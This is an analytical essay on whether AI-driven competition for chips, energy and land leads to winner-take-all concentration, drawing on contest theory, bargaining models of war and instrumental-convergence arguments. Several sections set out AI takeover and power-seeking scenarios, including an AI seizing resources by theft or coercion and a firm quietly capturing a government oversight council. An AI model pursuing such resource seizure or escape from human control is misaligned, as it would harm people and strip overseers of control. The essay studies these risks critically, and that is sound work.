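# Whether AI control of scarce resources leads to winner-take-all concentration

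## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial intelligence depends on resources that two users cannot both use at once, including computer chips, electricity and land for data centres. Some philosophers, economists and AI researchers worry that whoever has the best AI will use it to get more of these resources, use those to build better AI, and repeat the cycle until one person, firm, state or machine holds nearly everything. The worry is mostly about AI more advanced than today's, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do every economically valuable task that people can do, and superintelligence, which would outperform the best human minds in practically every field.

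Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI raises its holder's power to acquire and use resources.
2. Some of the resources that matter are limited, and one user's use denies them to others.
3. An advantage in AI therefore compounds, or decides the contests over those resources.
4. One holder ends with nearly everything, though it began with much less. This is the winner-take-all outcome.
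5. The world is worse off.

Step 1 has a plausible mechanism. The careers charity 80,000 Hours notes in *Extreme power concentration* that large undertakings need many people: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Someone has to persuade all those people that the work is at least acceptable, which the owner of an AI workforce would not have to do. Step 2 is hard to dispute. The "therefore" in step 3 is the first problem, because a greater power to acquire things does not necessarily make a lead grow. Rivals may copy the technology, landowners may raise their prices, and weaker parties may combine against the leader.

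The argument also combines three claims that need separate evidence: that control will concentrate, that the holder will use coercion, and that welfare will fall. Any of the three can happen alone. A bakery that halves its costs may go from a tenth of the market to nine tenths by selling cheaper bread, without threatening anyone and while leaving most people better fed. A government may force a farmer to sell a strip of land for a flood barrier at a fair price. This is coercion, but it hardly changes who owns the land, and the town benefits. A thousand equal fishing boats may empty a sea without any threats and without any boat gaining a larger share of the catch. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis (Turner, 2022), opens with a similar case involving AI, in which thousands of narrow systems compete for people's money and attention, nobody can remove them,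 and humanity loses control of its future without any winner.

### Rivalrous, scarce and fixed

A resource is rivalrous if one user's use denies it to others. An hour on a chip is rivalrous, but the trained model that runs on the chip is not, because copying it costs almost nothing and leaves the original intact. A resource is scarce if, at a price of zero, people would want more of it than there is. Sunlight on an empty desert is rivalrous (a panel shades the ground beneath it) but hardly scarce, while a secret model is scarce for everyone except its owner without being rivalrous. A lead that rests on software therefore lasts only as long as secrecy or law keeps copies from spreading, a limit that does not apply to a lead that rests on chips or land.

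In a fixed-sum model the total does not change, so one party's gain is another's loss. In a positive-sum model trade, investment or invention can enlarge the total, and everyone can gain. The same situation may contain both. Suppose two farmers hold 50 plots each, and every plot yields one tonne. One farmer finds a method that triples yields and acquires 20 of the other's plots. The division of land is fixed-sum, and it is now 70 plots to 30. But if the method spreads, the farmer with 30 plots harvests 90 tonnes, up from 50 tonnes on 50 plots. A party with a share *s* of a total *Y* gains whenever *sY* rises, even if *s* falls.

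If the method does not spread, that farmer harvests 30 tonnes and is poorer, even though total output has risen from 100 tonnes to 240. And if the two farmers care about relative strength because each fears the other's army, growth in the total does not reassure either of them. So an economy can grow while the resource it is built on stays fixed, but whether the smaller holder shares in the growth depends on diffusion (the spread of technology by copying, trade, hiring or theft) and on what the holders want the resource for.

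How fixed the resources are depends on the time span. Manufacturers can make more chips, but a new fabrication plant takes years to build and bring to full production, so next year's supply is largely settled. Over longer periods, supply has grown very fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what would follow if AI could do the work of human researchers, estimates that the computation used in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. That figure reflects higher spending as well as better chips, so it overstates growth in the world's supply. Hoarded chips also lose value as better ones arrive.

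World electricity generation has grown by a few per cent a year in recent decades, and a new power station takes anywhere from a year or two to well over a decade to build. The stock of minerals in the Earth's crust is finite, but the amount that miners can profitably extract rises with prices and exploration. A new mine often needs more than ten years between discovery and first production. The supply of land barely grows, because little is reclaimed from the sea. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts about one part in two billion. Nobody can raise that output, but the amount of sunlight that people collect in space could keep growing from almost nothing for a very long time. Nearly everything on the list is therefore effectively fixed over a few months, but over twenty years this is true mainly of land.

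### Measuring concentration

Concentration here means a rise in the share of a resource, income or power held by the largest holder or the few largest. The simplest measure is the top share. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index also includes the other holders, by adding up the squares of every holder's percentage share. It is 10,000 for a single holder and near zero for a very large number of tiny holders. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same value.

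| Shares (%) | Top share (%) | Index | Equivalent number of equal holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 2,500 | 4.0 |
| 40, 20, 20, 20 | 40 | 2,800 | 3.6 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 40 | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1 | 97 | 9,412 | 1.1 |

The two middle rows have the same top share, but the leader faces one holder of equal size in one row and three holders half its size in the other. The index reflects that difference, but the choice of which share to measure has to be made separately. A firm might own most of the world's advanced chips but earn a small part of the world's income, or earn most of that income but have no army. 80,000 Hours notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. A company that starts just under 1% would have to multiply its share about a hundredfold to take nearly everything. Neither the top share nor the index measures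 coercion or welfare.

### Who holds the AI

"The holder" in step 1 could be a person or firm that owns AI, a state that directs it, or an AI system that pursues its own ends. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats AI takeover and takeover by the humans who control superintelligence as distinct dangers. The economist Anton Korinek draws a similar distinction in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article from his university's Darden School of Business. He describes one scenario in which the wealthiest people enhance themselves with AI until they are effectively a separate species, and another in which autonomous machines run an economy that doesn't need humans. Korinek expects ordinary people to lose in both, as the more productive party commands a growing share of scarce resources. This loss would happen through income and would not require violence.

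The obstacles differ by holder. A firm's property exists because a state enforces it, and the state can tax or seize it. A state already has soldiers and tax collectors but faces other states. An AI system acting for itself would start with no legal title to anything, and its success would be the worst for human welfare because its ends need not include anyone's comfort. In practice, these kinds of holder may blend. 80,000 Hours describes an invented company, Apex AI, which obtains three of nine seats on a government council that oversees American AI and supplies the council's advisers and security systems. Within a few years, its executives could seize the council but don't need to, because their systems already steer its decisions.

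### Why agents with different goals would seek the same resources

People and states want resources for familiar reasons, but the claim that an AI system would want them too needs an argument. The usual argument is that power and resources are instrumentally convergent goals. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* describes this as the claim that a wide variety of agents will find power conducive to their goals and hence will pursue it.

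The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave the argument its early form. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2007, in print 2008) describes "drives" that would appear in sufficiently advanced AI of any design, by which he meant tendencies that are present unless someone counteracts them. The accompanying *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009) names the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. His standard example is a robot that cares only about winning chess games. More computing power would help it win, and so would money for chess tutors, and nothing in its goal counts against breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013) adds that such systems would hurry, since an early claim on a resource keeps others out, and that they would take what others own "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". It also includes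 inventing better ways to use existing resources, which is positive-sum, so the drive alone does not determine which method a system would use.

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. Its model universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it puts on the final state of each. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions, and what it can do in a region depends on what it has allocated there. A "cheap lunch" is a sequence of actions that gives back all the resources it uses and at some point yields new ones. Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and let *u* be the highest utility it can get from the other regions without drawing on *i*. If a cheap lunch in region *i* can supply a plan elsewhere that is worth more than *u*, then every optimal strategy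 takes resources from *i*. If the agent does care about region *i*, the result still holds when the plan elsewhere is worth more than *u* + Δ*u*ᵢ, where Δ*u*ᵢ is the difference in value to the agent between the region's best and worst states.

In a toy case, each region is a string of *m* bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions together start with at least *m* zeros, it burns every bit, or all but one, in the region it does not care about.

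Frank Tipler had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would simply leave humanity alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that, even with plenty elsewhere, an agent would pass over the Earth only if stripping it used more resources than it yielded. Each square metre of land receives around 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores roughly ten times that. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it depends heavily on how many resources the taking uses up. The model has one optimising agent and treats all others as parts of the environment whose behaviour it can predict. Seizing resources by war is also not an easy gain, because war permanently uses some of them up. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade for as long as trade yields more than force, but they think it reasonable to assume that it does only while the machine is not much more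 powerful than the human race as a whole. Their theorems therefore support a motive for concentration, and for coercion where it takes few resources, but do not show that the agent would win against rivals.

Bostrom (2012) noted the same gap in *The Superintelligent Will*. His strongest case for unlimited acquisition was about a "singleton", an agent with no significant rivals. Even if it cared only about one small volume of space, it could use distant matter to build defences around that volume and computers to plan for it. He was much more careful about agents that compete with others of similar power. For them, further acquisition may not be worthwhile, and there are strategic complications "that we do not currently fully comprehend".

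Later formal work has not closed the gap. Turner proves that, in a range of settings, most goals have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids shutdown. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but doubts how much it predicts, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they bring.

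### Decisive strategic advantage

To get from wanting resources to holding nearly all of them, an agent needs the means. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014) Bostrom named the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage: a lead, in technology and otherwise, large enough for complete world domination. The term describes a capacity, which its holder might never use. It is also more than a catastrophe requires, since an AI could wreck a civilisation and perish with it, which would be a vast loss of welfare with no winner. (RAND, an American research organisation, has a separate term, decisive economic advantage, for a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance.)

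People disagreed from the start about whether a small group could ever reach such a position. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online reading group's session on the book, one reader cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and the Incas, in which a few hundred men brought down empires. Others answered that disease was a major cause and that local rebels joined the Spaniards in large numbers. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calculated that if a project with a budget of $1 billion became 10,000 times as productive, it would have the equivalent of $10 trillion, still a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would be smaller than the world's militaries. He thought others were considerably more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to begin stealing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

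Christiano did allow one realistic route to concentration, an abrupt change in the relative value of resources. If the capacity to do AI research quickly went from a small part of the world's wealth to most of it, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. The change would have to be fast and catch others unprepared, which he thought was not too likely, and even less likely if people communicated clearly about what was coming.

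## Contests over a resource of fixed size

An agent that wants a resource still has to get it from others who want it too. Economists often analyse such struggles with a model by Gordon Tullock, who studied spending on lobbying, which can win a privilege but produces nothing. In such a contest, the prize stays the same size whatever the sides do, and nobody gets back what they spent trying to win it. *The theory of contests*, a survey of the field, gives the example of two political parties that buy advertising to win office. This example involves no coercion, but economists apply the same mathematics to wars.

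### The Tullock contest

Suppose that *n* firms want the only spare grid connection in a region, which is worth *V* to each of them. Firm *i* spends *x*ᵢ dollars on lawyers, engineers and lobbyists. Its chance of winning is its effort to the power *m*, divided by the sum of all the firms' efforts to that power:

*p*ᵢ = *x*ᵢᵐ / (*x*₁ᵐ + *x*₂ᵐ + … + *x*ₙᵐ)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest. If one firm makes twice the effort of its only rival, its odds of winning are about 1.4 to 1 when *m* = 0.5, 2 to 1 when *m* = 1, and 4 to 1 when *m* = 2.

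Each firm wants the largest expected gain, *p*ᵢ*V* − *x*ᵢ. At the margin, an extra dollar raises its chance of winning by *m* · *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / *x*ᵢ. The firm goes on spending until that extra chance, multiplied by *V*, is worth exactly the dollar it costs. This happens when

*x*ᵢ = *m* · *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) · *V*

If the firms are alike, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning and spends *m*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*². Together they spend a fraction *m*(*n* − 1)/*n* of the prize's value, which is called the rent dissipation. With *m* = 1, two rivals spend half the prize's value and ten spend 90% of it. If the connection is worth $100 million, each firm's expected gain is then $25 million with two firms and $1 million with ten.

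The formula holds only while a firm expects to win at least as much as it spends. Its expected winnings are *V*/*n*, and its spending exceeds them once *m* is above *n*/(*n* − 1), which is 2 for two firms and about 1.11 for ten. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* gives the same limit as the exact condition for an equilibrium in which every firm chooses a definite level of effort. Above it, firms have to randomise. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993), in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2*, proved that the rivals' expected spending does not exceed the prize in any equilibrium, although some early writers had thought it would above this limit. Spending in a single contest can still exceed the prize if both sides happen to choose a high effort.

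### When AI makes effort cheaper for one side

Suppose there are two firms, *m* = 1, and one firm has an AI system that does the legal and engineering work at a ninth of the usual cost. The spending rule still holds if *x*ᵢ stands for money instead of effort. With two firms, *p*(1 − *p*) is the same for both, so they spend the same amount. But the firm with the AI gets nine times as much effort for its money, so it wins 90% of the time. Each firm spends 0.9 × 0.1 of the prize, or 9%, and total spending falls from 50% of the prize to 18%.

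*Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power*, a set of lecture notes, reaches the same result by treating the advantage as fighting skill. If one side's effort is λ times as effective as the other's, that side wins with probability λ/(1 + λ), and the two sides' combined spending equals 2λ/(1 + λ)² of the prize's value.

| Leader's advantage (λ) | Leader's chance of winning (%) | Total spending (% of prize) | Leader's expected net gain (% of prize) | Follower's expected net gain (% of prize) |
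|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 75 | 37.5 | 56.25 | 6.25 |
| 9 | 90 | 18 | 81 | 1 |
| 99 | 99 | 2 | 98 | 0.01 |

A lopsided contest therefore concentrates the resource more but wastes less money, because the follower has little to gain by spending and the leader has little need to. The ninefold advantage raises the two firms' combined net monetary gain from 50% to 82% of the prize, but it cuts the follower's expected gain from 25% to 1%. Whether this raises aggregate welfare depends on who the firms are and how much each needs the money.

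If both firms get the same AI, however, each still spends 25% of the prize and has an even chance of winning, although the money now buys nine times as much effort. In this model, cheaper effort reduces waste only when it is not equally available to both firms.

Adding rivals does little to reduce a strong leader's chance of winning. If one firm out of ten has the ninefold advantage and *m* is still 1, it wins 89% of the time, only slightly less often than against a single opponent. The other nine compete with each other as well as with the leader, and each has about a 1.2% chance. Total spending is about 21% of the prize, compared with 90% when all ten firms are equally matched.

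One firm gets the whole grid connection with or without AI, and the AI only changes which firm is likely to get it. Concentration arises when such contests are repeated. Over a hundred separate contests, a firm whose AI gives it a 90% chance of winning each one would end up with about ninety connections, leaving about ten for its rival.

The value of a cost advantage depends on decisiveness, *m*. With *m* = 0.5, a ninefold advantage gives odds of only 3 to 1. With the same advantage and *m* above about 1.09, the follower would lose money on average by spending the amount the formula prescribes, and the simple equilibrium disappears. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) notes that very little is known about whether an equilibrium exists when the contestants differ and returns to effort are increasing. This gap matters here because it would include a world with many unequal AI developers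 and highly decisive technology.

The saving in waste also depends on the fight being over a single prize. *Fighting against the odds* (Mehlum and Moene 2005) studies struggles in which the winner gains an edge in the next one, as a government does when it controls the army and the police. One victory may then guarantee the next, so there is more to fight for, and the paper finds that fighting can become more intense as the sides become more unequal. The ninefold case makes this plausible. If the winner's future position is worth four times the immediate prize, the total stake is five times as large, and wasting 18% of it means wasting 90% of the immediate prize. Chips are a resource of this kind, since whoever wins them can use them to compete for more. A lopsided contest over chips might therefore lead to both high concentration and high waste.

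### Choosing between producing and fighting

In the basic contest, a side's wealth does not affect its chances unless it runs out of money. *Contest Models of War* considers a rich and a poor nation with equal fighting skill that dispute a resource neither owns. If the poor nation has at least a quarter of the prize's value to spend, both nations make the same effort and have the same chance of winning. Below that level, the poor nation spends everything it has. Even if its entire wealth equals 4% of the prize's value, it wins 20% of the time, because its rich opponent finds it worthwhile to spend only 16% of that value. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions nearly guarantee this result, since they make fighting skill independent of wealth. That independence looks doubtful for AI, because a large stock of chips is a form of wealth that may also make each soldier, lawyer or hacker more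 effective.

The economist Jack Hirshleifer went further and let each side choose how to divide its resources between production and fighting. In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), he argued that the poorer side often improves its relative position because it has more reason to fight hard. Heley (2022) sets out the equations in an implementation also called *The Paradox of Power*. Side *i* divides its resources *R*ᵢ into productive effort *E*ᵢ and fighting effort *F*ᵢ. The productive efforts of both sides combine into a total income *I* = *A*(*E*₁^(1/*s*) + *E*₂^(1/*s*))^*s*, and the sides fight over how to divide it.

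In the simplest version, *A* and *s* equal 1, so income is *E*₁ + *E*₂, and each side's share follows the Tullock formula. Suppose that *m* = 1 and the sides start with 70 and 30 units. In equilibrium, each puts 25 units into fighting. The richer side produces 45 units and the poorer side 5, and they split the total of 50 equally. The poorer side has caught up completely by putting five sixths of its resources into fighting, compared with little more than a third for the richer side. But its gain is only relative, because it would have had 30 units instead of 25 if neither side had fought and each had kept what it produced.

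With a more unequal start of 90 to 10, the poorer side puts everything into fighting, and the outcome depends heavily on decisiveness.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Total income | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income | Poorer side's share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4 | 46.8 | 21.6 | 32 |
| 2 | 67.6 | 56.4 | 11.2 | 17 |
| 3 | 69.2 | 62.3 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 4 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 4.8 | 7 |

When *m* = 1, the poorer side more than doubles what it began with. This gain shrinks as *m* rises, and at about *m* = 3 the poorer side's share of income is no larger than the tenth it started with. This fits Hirshleifer's conclusion that the richer side improves its relative position only when decisiveness is high enough. Total income hardly changes across the table, so in this example decisiveness mainly affects how the income is divided.

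When the parameter *s* is above 1, the two sides' productive efforts complement each other, so the richer side loses if its opponent stops working. An AI that could do the opponent's work would prevent that loss. AI could therefore make the richer side less dependent on its opponent even if it did nothing to improve weapons.

### Conditions under which several holders survive

In *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (1995), Hirshleifer asked whether anarchy can last, meaning a system in which participants seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant finds a balance between using the resources it has and fighting for more, so he did not regard anarchy as chaos. He found that this balance lasts only if decisiveness is low enough and everyone's income stays above the minimum they need to survive. Otherwise anarchy gives way either to a hierarchy or to what he called amorphy,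 in which nobody holds on to a territory, like fish in the open sea.

Decisiveness matters a great deal when the prize is itself the source of fighting strength. If two sides hold 60% and 40% of a territory, both devote the same fraction of their holdings to fighting, and the Tullock formula determines the next division, then each round raises the ratio of their holdings to the power *m*. With *m* = 0.5, the larger share falls to 55%, then 52.5%, and approaches one half. With *m* = 1, the shares don't change. With *m* = 1.5, the larger share rises to 65%, then 71%, and passes 99% in the sixth round, so the process is winner-take-all even from a modest lead.

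The smaller side can resist by devoting a larger fraction of its holdings to fighting. If its fraction is twice the leader's and *m* = 1.5, it can recover as long as the leader holds less than eight times as much. But the leader can also raise its fraction, and neither side can commit more than all of its holdings.

AI could plausibly raise or lower decisiveness. Millions of computers often share the same software flaw, so a side that was slightly better at finding such flaws might disable most of its opponent's systems at once. But cheap autonomous drones may help a small army hold ground against a large one, and a state with a secure nuclear arsenal can threaten a much stronger attacker with ruin. The outcome in the models depends heavily on *m*, but they give no reason to expect a particular value.

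The effect on incomes depends largely on how widely AI spreads. If every holder has it, each can produce more and stay above the minimum more easily. If only the leader has it, smaller holders may find that nobody needs their labour or that they cannot afford an adequate defence. They could then drop out even in a contest of low decisiveness.

Hirshleifer treated each side as a single actor, but real armies consist of people who would each prefer someone else to take the risks. Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, adds this free-riding to the model and finds, contrary to Hirshleifer, that fighting and production remain in a stable balance even when decisiveness is well above one. High decisiveness does make the balance easier to upset. AI might remove this protection, because a force of machines that carry out one person's orders has no members who hold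 back to save themselves. Such a force would be much closer to the single actor in Hirshleifer's model, where anarchy does break down.

Papazyan (2025), in *The Economics of Power Consolidation*, gives a more pessimistic account that does not depend on AI. He treats power as an asset that families or groups build up over generations and that raises their chances in each conflict over resources. Closely matched rivals push one another to accumulate power, so none of them gets far ahead. Rivals that are far ahead or far behind have less reason to accumulate it, which tends to preserve large gaps. Competition between close rivals can maintain equality in small societies, but Papazyan proves that equality always becomes unstable once the population is large enough, leaving only strong dictatorships and sufficiently concentrated oligarchies stable. This happens even if accumulating power is no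 easier for the powerful.

Papazyan's theorem is strong evidence that unchecked competition can concentrate power, but only in a particular kind of model. It assumes that the chance of victory depends on the difference between the sides' power, while in a Tullock contest it depends on the ratio. If one side has 2 units of power and the other has 1, multiplying both by 100 leaves the odds unchanged in a Tullock contest but makes the stronger side's advantage overwhelming in Papazyan's model. Neither assumption is obviously right for AI. The theorem's outcome is an oligarchy, which has several holders, so it supports concentration more clearly than winner-take-all.

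*Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (de Miguel-Arribas, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a simulation of 10,000 simple agents on a grid. Each agent could cooperate with its neighbours, exploit them or fight them, and agents tended to copy more successful neighbours. Fights followed the Tullock formula, mostly with decisiveness below one. When fighters staked enough of their resources, they could survive alongside cooperators, and they delayed the exploiters' takeover. But only cooperation created wealth, so where it died out, agents competed for a shrinking pool. The study counts how many agents follow each strategy but does not measure how unequal their holdings are, so it provides limited evidence about concentration.

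### Seizure without cost

As one side's advantage grows without limit, the waste in a Tullock contest shrinks to nothing and the stronger side always wins. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, analyse a whole economy of this kind. They rank everyone by strength, and a stronger agent can take whatever a weaker one has. Taking costs nothing, and the weak cannot form alliances in the basic model. (Rubinstein's justification for leaving out the cost is that a weaker agent who knows it will lose may simply hand over its goods.)

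In equilibrium, the strongest agent takes the bundle it likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on. Suppose there are 100 plots of land and each agent can use at most 60. The strongest takes 60, the second takes 40, and everyone else gets nothing. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that under standard assumptions this equilibrium exists, is unique and is efficient, in the sense that nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. An allocation can be efficient in this sense even if some agents starve, so efficiency does not show that aggregate welfare is high.

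Even the efficiency result depends on the model's assumptions. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* warns that once agents also produce things, the strongest agent may take a mix of inputs that suits it no better than another mix but leaves less for all the weaker agents. *Pareto-minimality in the jungle* finds that when some agents are equally strong, there can be several equilibria, not all of them efficient.

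Piccione and Rubinstein also show that coercion and trade can produce the same distribution. In one example, a chief owns all the houses and wants only gold, while merchants have gold and want houses. When they trade, the richest merchant gets the house he likes best, and the second richest gets his favourite among the rest. If the merchants rank the same in strength as in wealth, coercion assigns the same houses to the same people. An unequal distribution is therefore not evidence that anyone used force.

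Piccione and Rubinstein acknowledge that the strongest agent in their model would take all the resources if there were no limit on how much it could use. They defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, but acknowledge that this does not cover people who want wealth for influence or status. The defence is weaker still for an AI whose goal has no natural stopping point.

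### Why a superior AI might hold back

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, studies a superintelligent AI in a "jungle" model, where stronger agents can take resources from weaker ones. His example is Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Humans hold resources and have strengths between 0 and 1. If the AI is stronger than all of them and can always use more resources, the only equilibrium is that it takes everything. If it reaches a point where more resources are of no use to it, some will be left over.

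A new AI would not begin with that strength, so Gans also lets it use resources to gain strength. Humans of strength *s* hold resources *f*(*s*), and *c*(*s*) is the amount of resources needed to reach that strength. The AI reaches the highest strength if each step brings in more resources than it uses, meaning *f*(*s*) is always greater than the slope of *c*(*s*), and if the AI can cover each step with what it has already taken from weaker people.

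For example, suppose humans hold 100 units, spread evenly over a strength scale from 0 to 1. If overpowering everyone up to strength *s* uses up 30*s*² units, even the last step, which uses the most, yields more than it uses, so the AI takes everything. If it uses up 80*s*² units, the AI stops at a strength of 0.625, having taken 62.5 units and used up half that amount to do so. So even without alliances, an AI that wants everything may stop partway if overpowering the strongest humans would use up more than they hold.

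Gans then gives a reason why the AI might never try to gain power. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip maximiser would then be in the same position as the humans who built it, creating something stronger than itself that has different goals and a use for the same resources. It could expect to lose everything, so it would never switch that AI on. It would still use research AIs, because they would have no power to take anything from it. It would have to get any resources through voluntary trade.

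The argument is ingenious but depends on many assumptions. Gans considers whether the AI could give its offspring the goal of handing over resources. He replies that the offspring could never be certain it had gathered enough power or finished its work, so it would keep resources for itself. He leaves open whether an AI could instead improve itself directly while keeping its goals, and accepts that the original danger would return if it could.

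Weapons are also a problem for his argument. A drone or a piece of malicious software can add to its owner's power without having goals of its own, so an AI could perhaps become much stronger by acquiring weapons, as people usually have, without creating a rival.

The risk that its offspring will be disloyal does not necessarily deter an AI from creating it. Gans assumes the AI chooses between certain loss and keeping what it has. But suppose there is some chance that the offspring stays loyal and seizes everything for its creator. An AI that cares only about the expected number of paperclips, and whose output is proportional to its resources, should then take the gamble whenever that chance exceeds the share of the world's resources it already holds. With a 1% share, it would accept any chance above 1%. The restraint is therefore weakest in an AI that holds few resources, as Gans's AI does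 at the start.

Even if the AI restricts itself to trade, Gans goes too far when he concludes that humans cannot be worse off. An owner who sells land to the AI presumably gains, but a tenant who can no longer afford the rent loses, and so does anyone else who wanted to buy the land. Trade removes the coercion, but ownership can still become concentrated.

Gans's argument also depends on AI remaining difficult to control. A person or government with an AI that reliably obeys has no reason to fear switching it on, and could use it to take resources from others. Progress on the control problem would make an AI takeover less likely, but the fear Gans describes would no longer restrain the people who direct the AI.

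## When rivals fight over a resource and when they trade or divide it

The two firms that each spend $25 million fighting over a $100 million grid connection would both do better to toss a coin for it and keep their money. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) makes the same point about war. It argues that because fighting is costly, there is always some peaceful division that both sides would prefer. An explanation of why rational rivals fight therefore has to identify what stops them from agreeing on one.

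### The bargaining range

Suppose that A and B dispute a territory worth 1. A would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would cost the two sides *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ. War is then worth *p* − *c*ᴀ to A and 1 − *p* − *c*ʙ to B. If A's share in a peaceful division is *x*, both sides prefer peace whenever

*p* − *c*ᴀ < *x* < *p* + *c*ʙ

The bargaining range is the set of divisions that both sides prefer to war, and its width is the combined cost of fighting. In Fearon's example, two players can divide $100, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each player, so both do better with any split that gives each of them between $31 and $69.

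The result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it exactly. It also assumes that neither side enjoys gambling for its own sake and that the prize can be divided finely enough for some division to fall within the range.

A division that avoids war can still be very unequal. If one player's chance of winning rises to 90%, fighting is worth $70 to that player and −$10 to the other, who would rather accept nothing than fight. A much stronger side could therefore take nearly everything without fighting, although the threat of war would still make the settlement coercive. Fearon's argument gives much less reason to doubt that AI will lead to concentration than to doubt that it will lead to war.

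### Secrets and prizes that cannot be split

If both players in the $100 example are certain of winning, each values fighting at $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy them both. Fearon argues that fully rational sides with the same information would agree on the odds, so they can disagree this much only if at least one knows something the other doesn't. They could in principle share what they know, but each has a reason to bluff about its strength or hide its plans.

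Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Japan and Russia. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew much more about how its reformed army would perform. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army's quality, and if Japan had revealed its plan of attack, the plan might have failed.

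AI could make this problem worse. A state that finds a flaw in its rival's computer networks can't easily prove that it has done so without giving the rival a chance to fix the flaw. Better AI analysts might resolve disagreements that come from bad reasoning, but they would not remove either side's reasons for secrecy.

Prizes that cannot be split are a less convincing explanation of war. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but the losing side can receive money or a concession on some other issue. Fearon notes that Mafia bosses have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell (2006) extends this point in *War as a Commitment Problem* by comparing a lottery with war. If a war gives A the whole prize with probability *p* and destroys a fraction *d* of it, the war is worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A. A lottery with the same odds is worth *p* to A, and its rival B also does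 better than it would in a war. But the loser of the lottery may go to war anyway. Rivals could share control of the first superintelligence or draw lots for it, even though it might look indivisible, if they could trust one another to respect the result.

### When one side expects to become weaker

A commitment problem arises when a deal would benefit both sides but one of them could not be relied on to keep it. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers, each of whom would rather live in peace than have a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to.

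A large first-strike advantage creates this problem between states. In the $100 example, suppose whoever attacks first wins 75% of the time. A surprise attack is then worth $55 to each player, so keeping both peaceful would take $110. If the first attacker wins only 65% of the time, a surprise attack is worth $45 and an even split is stable. AI might increase this advantage, for instance if a cyberattack could disable the defender's weapons. Fearon doubts that this mechanism often causes wars alone, because even in July 1914 leaders did not think one side would want to attack whatever they agreed. He thinks it more plausible that first-strike advantages narrow the bargaining range and so make other causes of war more dangerous.

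He considers preventive war, in which a declining side attacks before its rival becomes too strong, more common. To illustrate Powell's version of the argument, suppose a resource yields 1 unit in every period and both sides value a unit in the next period at 0.9 of a unit now. The whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The winner of a war gets the stream permanently, but the war destroys 20% of it. The declining side has a 50% chance of winning a war today, but only a 10% chance from the next period on.

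Fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 to the declining side. To avoid a war, the rising side can give up all of this period's unit and promise a generous share later. But from the next period on, the rising side could get 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 by fighting, so the declining side wouldn't believe a promise to accept less. That leaves at most 2.8 for the declining side, which is worth 2.52 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 2.52 = 3.52, which is less than 4, so the declining side attacks. The war leaves the two sides with 8 units between them instead of 10.

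If war destroys half the resource, fighting now is worth only 2.5 to the declining side, and the outcome depends on what the rising side can promise. The rising side could later get 4.5 by fighting, which leaves up to 5.5 for its rival and makes waiting worth up to 5.95. But if the rising side dictates the later terms, it will offer only the 0.5 its rival could get by fighting then, and waiting is worth 1.45. The declining side makes the offers in Powell's model, while the rising side makes the demands in Fearon's.

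| Share of resource destroyed by war (%) | Value of war now to declining side | Value of waiting if rising side dictates later terms | Value of waiting if declining side does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.0 | 1.72 | 3.52 | War |
| 50 | 2.5 | 1.45 | 5.95 | Depends on later terms |
| 80 | 1.0 | 1.18 | 8.38 | Peace |

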